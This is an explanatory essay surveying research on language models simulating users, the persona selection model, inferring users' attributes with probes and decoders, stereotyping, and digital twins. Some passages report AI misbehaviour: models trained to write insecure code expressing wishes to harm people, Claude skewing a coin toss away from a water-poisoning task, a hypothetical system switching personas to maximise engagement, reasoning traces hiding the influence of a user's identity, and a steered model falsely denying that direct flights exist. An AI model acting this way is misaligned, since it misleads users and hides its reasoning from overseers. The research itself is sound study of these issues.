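When base models simulate users, they sometimes wander off the subject, and over a long conversation they can lose track of what the person they are imitating set out to do. Kang and colleagues tried combining a base model with a post-trained model in what they call a tandem. The base model writes several candidate messages, and the post-trained model reads the conversation and selects one. In one version, the selector first writes a plan for what the person believes, wants and intends. In another, it checks the candidates against a list of criteria and takes the first that passes. In both, it must copy the chosen message exactly, because otherwise it would rewrite the message in its own style.

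The tandem scored 0.87 on MultiWOZ with Mistral's base model writing and Qwen3-14B selecting, compared with 0.67 for the Mistral base model alone. This pairing also matched the order in which people make requests, give information and say thanks more closely than any single model did. But when Qwen3-14B's own base version did the writing, the tandem scored only 0.40 on MultiWOZ, compared with 0.71 for that base model alone. Kang and colleagues claim the best overall accuracy and diversity for their tandems, but on Reddit the selection step slightly lowered both the MAUVE score and the variety of the messages.

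Qwen3-14B also selected from candidates it had written itself, and this combination scored 0.73 on Reddit and 0.10 on MultiWOZ. Selection can remove unsuitable messages but can't add human variety missing from the candidates.

The models in these experiments are small compared with the leading assistants, and all of the conversations are in English. Reddit is a common source of pretraining text, so a base model may have seen some of the threads Kang and colleagues tested it on. They acknowledge that no single measure is enough to determine how faithful a simulated user is, and they rely on several measures that agree.

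### The persona selection model

If post-training makes a model worse at writing as people in general, it must make the model better at something else. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and adjusts the model's picture of that character's beliefs, preferences and sense of humour. They published this on the blog of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Their contribution is to state the idea and collect the evidence; they say it is not original and cite Andreas, janus and Shanahan's group, among others.

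Much of that evidence concerns cases where training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior broadly. Models trained to insert security flaws into code began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about character. Someone who inserts flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so by Bayes' rule the training examples make a malicious Assistant more probable. If the user in each example openly asks for insecure code, the same code is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad change does not appear.

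Evidence from inside the networks fits this account. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that controls how much this kind of training makes the model misbehave. It is also active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Other researchers found a direction in several models' activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base versions of these models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people, so the Assistant appears to be built from characters the model had already learned.

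Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains. In one of their experiments, a user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks, one that it tends to prefer and one that would help poison a city's water supply, and says that a coin toss will decide between them. The message breaks off just before the result of the toss. Claude continued it with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The same bias appeared across 50 versions of the experiment, while the base model gave each result a probability of about one half.

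The model was completing the user's words, and the result of a coin flip doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Marks and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters and that the network itself has acquired preferences. In either case, this is a problem for anyone who uses a post-trained model to predict what a user will say, because the prediction may lean towards what suits the Assistant.

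They also consider a case where the system pursues a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch to whichever persona each user finds engaging, without any of those personas caring about engagement. Knowing the Assistant's character would then not be enough to predict how the system treats its users.

Marks and colleagues are also uncertain whether the account will still hold as post-training grows. One reason to believe it is that post-training seems mostly to draw out what a model has already learned. They think this reason may weaken, because more training gives a model more opportunity to learn behaviour that belongs to no persona, but they find it plausible that the account will stay as useful as it has been. Their impression is that it did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded a great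 deal, but they offer no measurement of this. The widening gap between base and post-trained Qwen models shows that post-training now moves models further from human behaviour, but not whether the result is a more distinctive character or no longer a character.

At least some of a base model's abilities survive post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model continued it as if it were part of a programming file. The early GPT models handled the request for a poem about trees in much the same way. Kang and colleagues prompted their post-trained models only through instructions, so in effect they measured how well the Assistant plays a user. A bare transcript might have brought out more of the original ability, though Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models remained at a disadvantage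 across different prompt formats.

### Imitating users and serving them

A chat model writes the Assistant's turns, not the user's, so serving a user is a different task from imitating her. Suppose she wants a letter shortened and writes only "shorter pls". Imitating her means reproducing her spelling and impatience, while serving her requires knowing which paragraph she needs to keep. Knowing her well might help with both tasks, but practice at one need not improve the other.

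*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) shows that a better assistant can be worse at playing a user. In one test, a model playing a user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real user presumably wouldn't know it either. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time and otherwise offered an answer, as an assistant would. The smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in the role 80% of the time. In another test, the assistant suggested changing the subject. GPT-4o stuck to the user's original request in 71% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 89%.

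Comparisons like these suggest that making a better assistant does not reliably make a better imitation of a user. Naous and colleagues go further and conclude that better assistants make worse user simulators. In one of their tests, on a collection of conversations called PRISM, the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted real users' messages less well than the 1-billion-parameter model, with a perplexity of 36.3 against 20.8, although the two come from different Llama releases. Their other results are more mixed. On six aspects of realistic behaviour, such as varied opening messages and ending a conversation at the right time, the larger model in both the GPT-4o and Llama families did better on three and worse on the other three, sometimes by a trivial margin.

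Naous and colleagues then trained base models to play the user. They took 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o summarise what each user was trying to achieve, and trained the models to write the user's turns from the summary and the conversation so far. The larger model, UserLM-8b, stayed in the role of the user 94% of the time and kept to the original request 95% of the time. Its perplexity on PRISM was 7.4 (lower is better), compared with 27.3 when the same training started from the post-trained version of Llama instead of the base version.

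Before this training, though, the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model had a perplexity of 40.9 on the same messages, slightly worse than the post-trained assistant's 36.3. Without the summaries, the difference was much larger. This conflicts with the Berkeley results, perhaps partly because the studies used different messages. Kang and colleagues tested only messages from later in a conversation, when the transcript already shows how the person writes. Naous and colleagues included opening messages, where a base model has much less text to work from. If this difference explains the results, a base model's advantage depends on having some of the user's words to continue.

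The choice of simulated user also affects how well an assistant appears to perform. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to UserLM-8b behaving more like a real user, in that it repeats itself, phrases things indirectly and reveals information at an uneven pace. But UserLM-8b also added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, far more often than the GPT models did, and these may explain some of the drop. Real users add requirements too, but this experiment didn't measure how often.

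An assistant that imitates users badly may still understand them, just as a good doctor may do a poor impression of a patient. GPT-4o may correctly represent that a user doesn't know the answer and still give it when imitating that user, because post-training has so strongly rewarded answering. But the results do mean that the argument for reading intent can't treat a base model's ability to write convincingly as many people as evidence that the assistant built from it will serve any of them well.

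### Whose writing the model learns from

People influence a base model's priors in proportion to how much they have written. Suppose 10 of a forum's 1,000 members have posted 500 comments each and the other 990 have posted 5 each. The 10 have written 5,000 comments in total, and the 990 have written 4,950. If the comments are of similar length, 1% of the members wrote about half of the text a model learns from, and people who only read the forum contributed none of it.

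Kang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining text is poorly documented and reflects the demographics and habits of people who write online. They leave open which kinds of users it over-represents and under-represents. They argue that post-training adds further biases because it follows norms that the developers chose, which may not suit all users.

There is some evidence that base models can represent less common groups when the context points to them. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, had base models write life stories in response to open prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". He matched the stories to the demographic make-up of a group of survey respondents and put each story before the survey questions. The answers came closer to the distribution of opinions in Pew Research Center surveys than those from earlier ways of giving a model a persona, including for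 under-represented groups.

These are distributions of opinion across a population, and the people in the life stories are invented. The method also gives the model a description of the speaker, which an assistant often lacks. A model may reproduce the opinions of elderly farmers well after reading a farmer's life story, but still give far too little weight to the possibility that a user is an elderly farmer when one types a short question without mentioning age or occupation.

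### What the text leaves out

Other problems would remain even if everyone wrote the same amount. Kang and colleagues point out that models have trouble writing as if they lacked knowledge they have. A base model is trained on encyclopaedias and textbooks, and when it writes as a fourteen-year-old, it makes mistakes typical of that age, but usually less often than real fourteen-year-olds do. Post-trained models have learned still more specialist material. This makes it harder to infer what a user wants, because a request often depends on what the user doesn't know. A pupil who asks for help with an equation may be using a method that can't work, and a model that underestimates how common the mistake is may explain the wrong step.

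Text also records what people say much more fully than what they do. Kang and colleagues argue that people describe their past actions fairly directly, but that a statement about the future may express an intention, a wish or a goal, and many such statements come to nothing. Someone may announce every January that he will run a marathon and never enter one. They therefore recommend asking a simulated person what he has just done, because asking what he will do tends to produce an intention. Likewise, the messages an assistant can read may include plans that the user will never carry out.

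Simulated people can also be too coherent. When researchers give them personality questionnaires, their scores on individual traits look much like those of real people, but the correlations between traits are higher than in human populations. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because training text has fewer examples of how two traits go together than of single traits. To learn how they go together, a model needs text whose style reveals the writer's personality and in which the writer also describes both traits.

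Long records of a single person are also rare in pretraining text. Most of the dialogue is short or consists of posts with long gaps between them. Diaries that follow someone over months or years are an exception. Kang and colleagues are experimenting with simulated diaries to model how people change. The lifelong record Altman imagined would be unlike almost anything a current model has learned to continue.

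## What a model infers about a user from the user's own words

A model makes assumptions about a user long before it has a lifelong record of them. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, though the user never named a country or asked it to guess one. If the user had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the model would have answered as though they lived in Japan.

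Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a lab that studies the inner workings of AI systems, call an assumption of this kind a revealed belief because it shows in the model's answers. To measure one, they add a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence, and a second model judges what the first assumed in its reply. They use several such questions to check whether the assumption is consistent. For example, a model that treats the user as French should also answer "Paris" to a question about the capital.

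The euro rate would also suit an American planning a holiday in Paris, so the model could be wrong about the user's nationality and still give the right answer. The mistake would matter only if a question depended on where the user lives. For example, the address of a Paris licensing office would not help someone who lives in Ohio.

### Guessing attributes from text

Most measurements of accuracy come from studies that ask the model directly to infer facts about a writer. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected about 5,800 comments by 520 Reddit users and had nine models infer eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. On the Reddit comments, the most accurate model's first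 guess was right about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time.

The researchers had no survey of the users' true attributes, so they read each profile themselves, used a search engine for the hard cases, and recorded what they could work out. They recorded 1,184 attributes out of a possible 4,160. The 85% therefore measures how often a model agrees with a careful human reader about attributes the reader could find in the text. It excludes the other 2,976.

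*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 forum post, compares GPT-3.5's guesses about people with what they had stated about themselves. The model read about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles written in 2012 and chose between labels such as male and female. The baseline in the table is based only on how common each label is, not on the profile text. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others), so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst.

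| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Education | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The model did far worse on sexuality than someone who answered "straight" every time. Rescaling its probabilities to match the observed frequencies brought the Brier score down to 0.18, better than the baseline, so the essays contained usable evidence. The model had apparently given too much weight to the clues and too little to the rarity of the other labels, a mistake that the prior in the posterior formula is meant to prevent.

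Dating profiles are also unusually informative, because people write them to describe themselves. Accuracy at inferring gender was about ten points lower on essays that students wrote about set topics.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their age, gender and country. They removed the messages in which users explicitly described themselves and had Llama-3.3-70B infer these traits from the rest. The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. F1 combines how many members of a group the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group, and a perfect score is 1. Most of the evidence about country and gender was in the first 5% of a history.

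The score for country may be partly due to the filter, which looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but not country. Remarks that reveal a user's country may therefore have stayed in the text. The user's language is also a clue, since anyone who writes in Portuguese is unlikely to come from the other three countries.

Llama-3.3 is well behind the leading models of 2026, and none of these studies measures how much better those models would do with ordinary users. Larger models did consistently better in the Reddit study, but *Language Models Model Us* reports no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. It also describes a demonstration by janus in which GPT-4's base model identified the essayist Gwern, with 92% confidence, from a 300-word comment. Gwern has published a great deal online, and few users have published enough for a model to recognise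 them this way.

### Reading the user model with a linear probe

In all of these studies, someone asked the model about the writer. To find out whether a model also infers such things while doing other tasks, researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes text. They call any representation of the user in the activations a user model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for one in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 using linear probes, which are among the simplest classifiers.

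They first needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status in 13,900 conversations. They ran each conversation through Llama and recorded the activations of one layer at one token, which form a list x of 5,120 numbers. Then they fitted a list of weights θ, of the same length, so that

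p = σ(θ · x)

was close to 1 for users in a category, such as older adults, and close to 0 for everyone else. The product θ · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. Finally, they tested the probes on the fifth of the conversations that they had held back from the fitting. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

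Before taking these readings, the researchers added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or another attribute) to the conversation, which is close to asking the model. But a second set of probes read the last token of the user's own message, with nothing added, and still reached 91% to 96%, so most of the information was already there without the added words.

Chen and colleagues tested the user model on real people, who differ from the characters that GPT-3.5 writes. They built a dashboard that displays the user model beside the chat, and 19 people tried it while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the user model was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. These figures are rough because the participants were few and highly educated, and those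 who could see the display may have changed how they wrote.

Viegas (2024), a co-author of the dashboard study, raised a problem with such probes in a talk. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies the user as wealthy. The model may have inferred something about the user, or the probe may only be detecting words associated with wealth. A useful test would be a message from a chauffeur about his employer's Rolls-Royce.

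### Changing the user model

If the representation affects what the model writes, altering it should change the answers. Chen and colleagues tested this by shifting the activations in ten layers while the model wrote its reply:

x′ = x + Nv,

where v is the direction given by a probe's weights and N is the strength of the push, which they set to 8. They had 30 questions for each attribute. The model answered each question twice, for instance once with the user set to older adult and once to adolescent, and GPT-4 had to tell which answer was meant for whom. With the probes trained on users' own messages, it succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%.

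The changes went beyond tone. When a user asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A participant who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one after making the same change. The model might reasonably mention cheaper flights first to a user with a low income, but it should not deny that direct flights exist.

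A probe covers only one attribute, with a fixed list of possible values. Choi and colleagues wanted to ask about any attribute in plain words, so they trained a decoder that starts as a copy of the model under study. The decoder receives that model's activations where ordinary text would go, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and generates a written answer.

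To train the decoder, the researchers generated hidden descriptions of users, such as someone who exercises a few times a month, covering 80 attributes. They paired each description with a question that depends on the attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day. They kept the pairs in which the model's reply fitted the description, which left about 79,000 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 110,000 for Llama-3.1-70B. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it had no direct access to the description.

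They then tried the decoder on PRISM, the collection of real conversations that Naous and colleagues had used to test simulated users. With the smaller Llama model, the decoder matched the users' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model outright. The decoder is meant to detect what the model assumes about users, and it matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time. The 61% result also suggests that ordinary conversations reveal much less than dating profiles do, though the models and methods differ.

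Measuring a revealed belief is harder than the Eiffel Tower example makes it look, because the request itself can determine the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked the Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was nearly always a woman, whatever the conversation had been about. They found two requests that worked well for gender in the smaller model (an encyclopaedia infobox and an obituary), but none that worked well for the larger model or for other attributes.

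The researchers also used decoders to change the user model. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder's output changed, for example from "female" to "male", and then let the model continue from the altered activations. The model's replies usually changed to match when the decoder read every layer, but mostly did not when it read a single middle layer. The two decoders were about equally accurate at reading attributes, so a decoder can read a model's assumptions accurately without identifying the activations that determine its replies.

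As a check independent of the decoder, they searched the smaller model for individual neurons that influence which country it assigns to a user, and found 14 for France. Increasing these neurons' activations made the model more likely to treat the user as French. The decoder's answers shifted to match, although its training had not included this kind of change. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from users to a model's behaviour in general.

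### Stereotypes in place of evidence

When a model plays a "male user" to produce training data, it tends to write a stereotypical man, and a probe trained on that data may learn the stereotype. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) avoided this by training their probes only on introductions in which a user either stated an attribute or gave no information. They then used templates to build 14,000 six-round conversations in which a simulated user talks to one of three open models about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits.

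When the conversation covered topics stereotypically associated with Asian people, such as miso soup, the probe classified Gemma 2's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The assumption also affected the replies. After one such conversation, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

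A model infers a user's identity more accurately when the user states it, but stereotypes can still override the statement. If a man says he is a man and then asks about clothing design, his statement is nearly conclusive evidence of his gender, while the topic is very weak evidence. Yet in conversations where the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, probes indicated that Llama had inferred the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma was affected for most groups, and for some of them the stereotype outweighed the user's statement more often than not. These conversations were packed with stereotyped topics, so the effect would probably be weaker in real ones.

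Zaman and Garimella found the same pattern in real histories, though. They examined 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and identified four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. It classified half of the women as men. It also misjudged the country of about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerian users, often placing them in the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify the age group of any user aged 45 or over.

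More accurate probabilities would correct only some of these errors. Only 18 of the 212 Indian participants who supplied extra data were 45 or over. As with the paper summary written for the most likely reader, someone who always guesses the most likely age bracket could miss all 18, even with perfectly accurate probabilities.

### What users can see and correct

A user who suspects that a model has made a wrong assumption about them cannot rely on asking the model. When Neplenbroek and colleagues had users ask direct questions such as "What is my race?" after stereotyped conversations, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, even where the probes showed a large shift. Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B directly for the gender of PRISM users, and its answers were correct 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple choice, while the decoder was correct 47% of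 the time. The smaller Llama answered such questions much better, perhaps because its training made it less likely to refuse.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show the influence either. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the names and email addresses of 280 users, real and invented, and measured how the models' behaviour changed. The set-up is realistic because Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code places a logged-in user's email address in the model's context. The average effects were small. For 70 well-known people in AI, Claude Sonnet 5's confidence in predictions of its own behaviour was 1.4 percentage points lower than for ordinary users. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5.0 points lower, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

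In their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues could see only summaries of the models' reasoning, and they found explicit mentions of a recognisable user in just 0.84% of trials. In a comparison of 24 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never mentioned the user's identity, although it changed their behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned it in 63% of its reasoning traces. The researchers supplied the identities, so their results concern how models use knowledge of a user, not how well models infer it from prose.

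The dashboard let users see and override the model's assumptions about them. One man, who had said nothing about his gender, learned that the model was suggesting dresses because it had inferred that he was a woman. A woman found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male. Removing an assumption may be harder than replacing it. When Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards the identity a user had stated, the replies improved, but when they pushed towards "no information", the replies to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

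*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that the same ability creates a privacy risk, because a model that can adapt to unstated facts about people can also expose those facts.

### From an attribute to an intent

Even a well-supported inference may describe the user's current task rather than the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) had annotators read conversations and judge attributes extracted from them. Its list of possible reasons for doubting an attribute includes overgeneralising, building a strong claim from several weak clues, and mistaking a temporary task for a stable trait. For example, a user who asks for ten vegan recipes may eat meat and be cooking for a friend's wedding.

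Even a correct attribute can mislead a model. One participant in the dashboard study objected, "why didn't you recommend hiking when I said I was a girl?" The model had her gender right but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how she likes to exercise or travel.

Occupation is more informative than gender for many requests, but it also leaves the user's purpose uncertain. Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and the model knows she is a nurse. Perhaps 60% of nurses who ask this are checking a patient's chart, 25% have a child with a fever at home, and 15% are revising for an exam. If the model assumes she is asking about a patient, it will be wrong 40% of the time, even though it is right about her profession. A passing remark that her son was up all night would be better evidence of why she is asking.

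## Whether detailed data about one person lets a model predict that person

A model given only the fact that a user is a nurse has to rely on what nurses usually want. The third step of the chain assumes that with enough data about this particular nurse, the model can predict more accurately what the nurse wants. Researchers test that assumption with digital twins, which are language models given detailed data about one real person and meant to answer questions as that person would. The researchers ask the person the same questions and compare the answers.

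### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer followed a script that other researchers had written for an earlier project, starting with the person's life story, and asked follow-up questions. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

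To predict a participant's answers, Park and colleagues put the interview transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. In the 2024 version of the study, these twins scored 85% on the survey, compared with about 70% for twins given only demographic facts such as age and race. The researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that the score is therefore not a raw rate of agreement. If people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 68%, the twins score 68 / 80 = 85%.

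That version used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of 2026, and report the raw rates for 150 survey questions. The last column of the table shows each rate divided by the participants' self-agreement of 79.5%, which allows a rough comparison with the older figure.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to self-agreement |
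|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer takes no knowledge of the individual and already scores 75% on the relative measure, so a score of 85% is a smaller improvement than it sounds. Still, the interview closes half the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency, and the interview and survey together close two thirds of it.

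Self-agreement is also not an upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose a participant would answer yes to a question 70% of the time. Two of her answers would agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but a model that always predicts yes would be right 70% of the time. On that question, the model would score 121% relative to her self-agreement. A score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that a twin has captured 92% of what there is to know about someone.

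The interviews helped the twins because they contained some answers and let the twins infer others. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, the survey covers supervisors at work, and a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have one. To make sure that the interview questions did not just repeat the survey's, the researchers checked all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for overlap and removed 27 survey questions.

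Most of the benefit came from a small amount of text. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With the remaining fifth, the model was still almost seven points more accurate than with demographic facts alone, and the full transcript added only about two points more.

Personal data also helped predict personality. Predicting the sample's average scores for everyone produced an average error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale. The twins with both interview and survey data reduced this to 0.47, while participants differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30.

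In the games, by contrast, the data did not help. In one, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey, while guessing the sample's average choice gave 0.28. The participants' own choices were fairly stable, differing by 0.21 after two weeks, so there was something to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values and self-understanding, but not how these affect what they do when money is at stake.

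Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They designed the study and collected its data before founding the company, but revised the study afterward.

### Twins facing new questions

Many of the survey questions concerned subjects that the interview had covered, such as family and work. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether twins can also predict answers on subjects further from their data. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In an earlier test on questions from the dataset that had been withheld from the twins, the twins were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

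Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The topics included hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not choose which ones to report based on the results. Each twin answered the new questions with all of its person's earlier answers in the prompt, about 128,000 characters of text. The main model was the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

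For each outcome, they calculated

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A second measure is the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which is 1 if they line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
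|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

More than 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over knowing nothing about the person, and the 14 demographic facts alone achieved nearly all of that. The remaining difference of 0.002 is well within the range of chance. The personal data clearly improved the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between people's height and their intelligence. (The correlation for a model that knew nothing about the person is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, which led the model to different answers.)

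Correlations were higher for outcomes related to personality, conflict and people's interactions with technology. They were lower for politics, and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, perhaps because the twins tended to give that answer.

Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead of the older GPT-4.1 did not improve the predictions. Peng and colleagues also tried a DeepSeek model and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the dataset. The highest correlation among these options was 0.232, from plain GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned down. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1. None of these models is as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, so the best models of 2026 might do better.

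### How 85% and 0.20 can both be true

The two headline figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose that half of the participants answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answer 6. A model that predicts 5.5 for everyone is off by half a point each time, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.5/6, or about 0.92. But its predictions don't distinguish the participants who answered 5 from those who answered 6.

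Correlation can also improve with little or no change in accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins given full data might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins with full data rank the two people correctly. In one of the 19 studies, full data raised the correlation for a question about lack of control from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

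Which of the two measures matters depends on the decision. An assistant choosing which of its users would welcome a blunt tone needs to rank them correctly. An assistant deciding whether one user would accept a £200 hotel needs an estimate close to her actual limit, which a correct ranking of her against other travellers doesn't provide.

There are also two ways to calculate a correlation, and they can give very different results. One can compare a twin's answers with its person's answers across many questions, or compare all the twins with all the people on a single question. Suppose Ana and Ben rate three statements from 1 to 7:

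| | "Honesty matters" | "I would steal from a friend" | "I enjoy music" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| The model's guess for both | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Across the three questions, the model's guesses correlate with Ana's answers at 0.99 and with Ben's at 0.98. These high correlations reflect only what people in general think of honesty and theft. The model makes the same guess for Ana and Ben on each question, so it predicts none of the differences between them.

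Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study calculated its correlations across questions, whereas they calculated theirs across people. In the revised interview study's personality results, twins with only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with their participants, but their average error was 0.65, the same as predicting the sample's average scores for everyone. One would expect a high correlation across questions with so little individual accuracy if the model mostly predicted which traits people tend to score highly on.

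The choice of measure explains only part of the difference between the two studies, because interviews also improved the raw rate of matching answers by about nine points over demographics. The rest probably comes from how closely the personal data relates to the questions. A two-hour interview about someone's church and job gives a model a good deal of evidence about how they would answer a survey on religion and work, while their scores on a personality test reveal much less about whether they would share a particular news article.

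### Five ways the twins differ from people

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the twins' errors. They call the result a funhouse mirror because the twins distort people in consistent ways. They had not preregistered hypotheses about these patterns, so this part of the study is exploratory. Park and colleagues later checked for the same patterns in their own twins, which gives some idea of which ones persist with a newer model and different data.

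The twins are too much alike, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The answers of twins with full data were also closer on average to those of a model with no personal data (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the actual people (0.252 away). Peng and colleagues interpret this in Bayesian terms, with the base model supplying the prior and the personal data moving it too little.

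Part of this gap is unavoidable, since people's answers include chance variation that no prediction can reproduce. Less variation can also be a sign of good prediction. If guesses correlate with people's answers at 0.2 and have the right average, the mean squared error is smallest when the guesses' standard deviation is a fifth of the answers'. At the same correlation, guesses that vary as much as the answers have 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the squared error of guessing the average for everyone. A set of twins can therefore look like a realistic population and still predict its members less accurately than guessing the average would. An assistant that confidently tailors its replies to weak evidence about a user also risks doing worse than it would without tailoring.

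The twins also relied on stereotypes. Twins with full data gave answers closer to those of twins with only demographic facts (0.132 away) than to those of the people they were meant to predict. Similarly, the models in the previous section kept treating users as typical of a group even after the users had told them otherwise.

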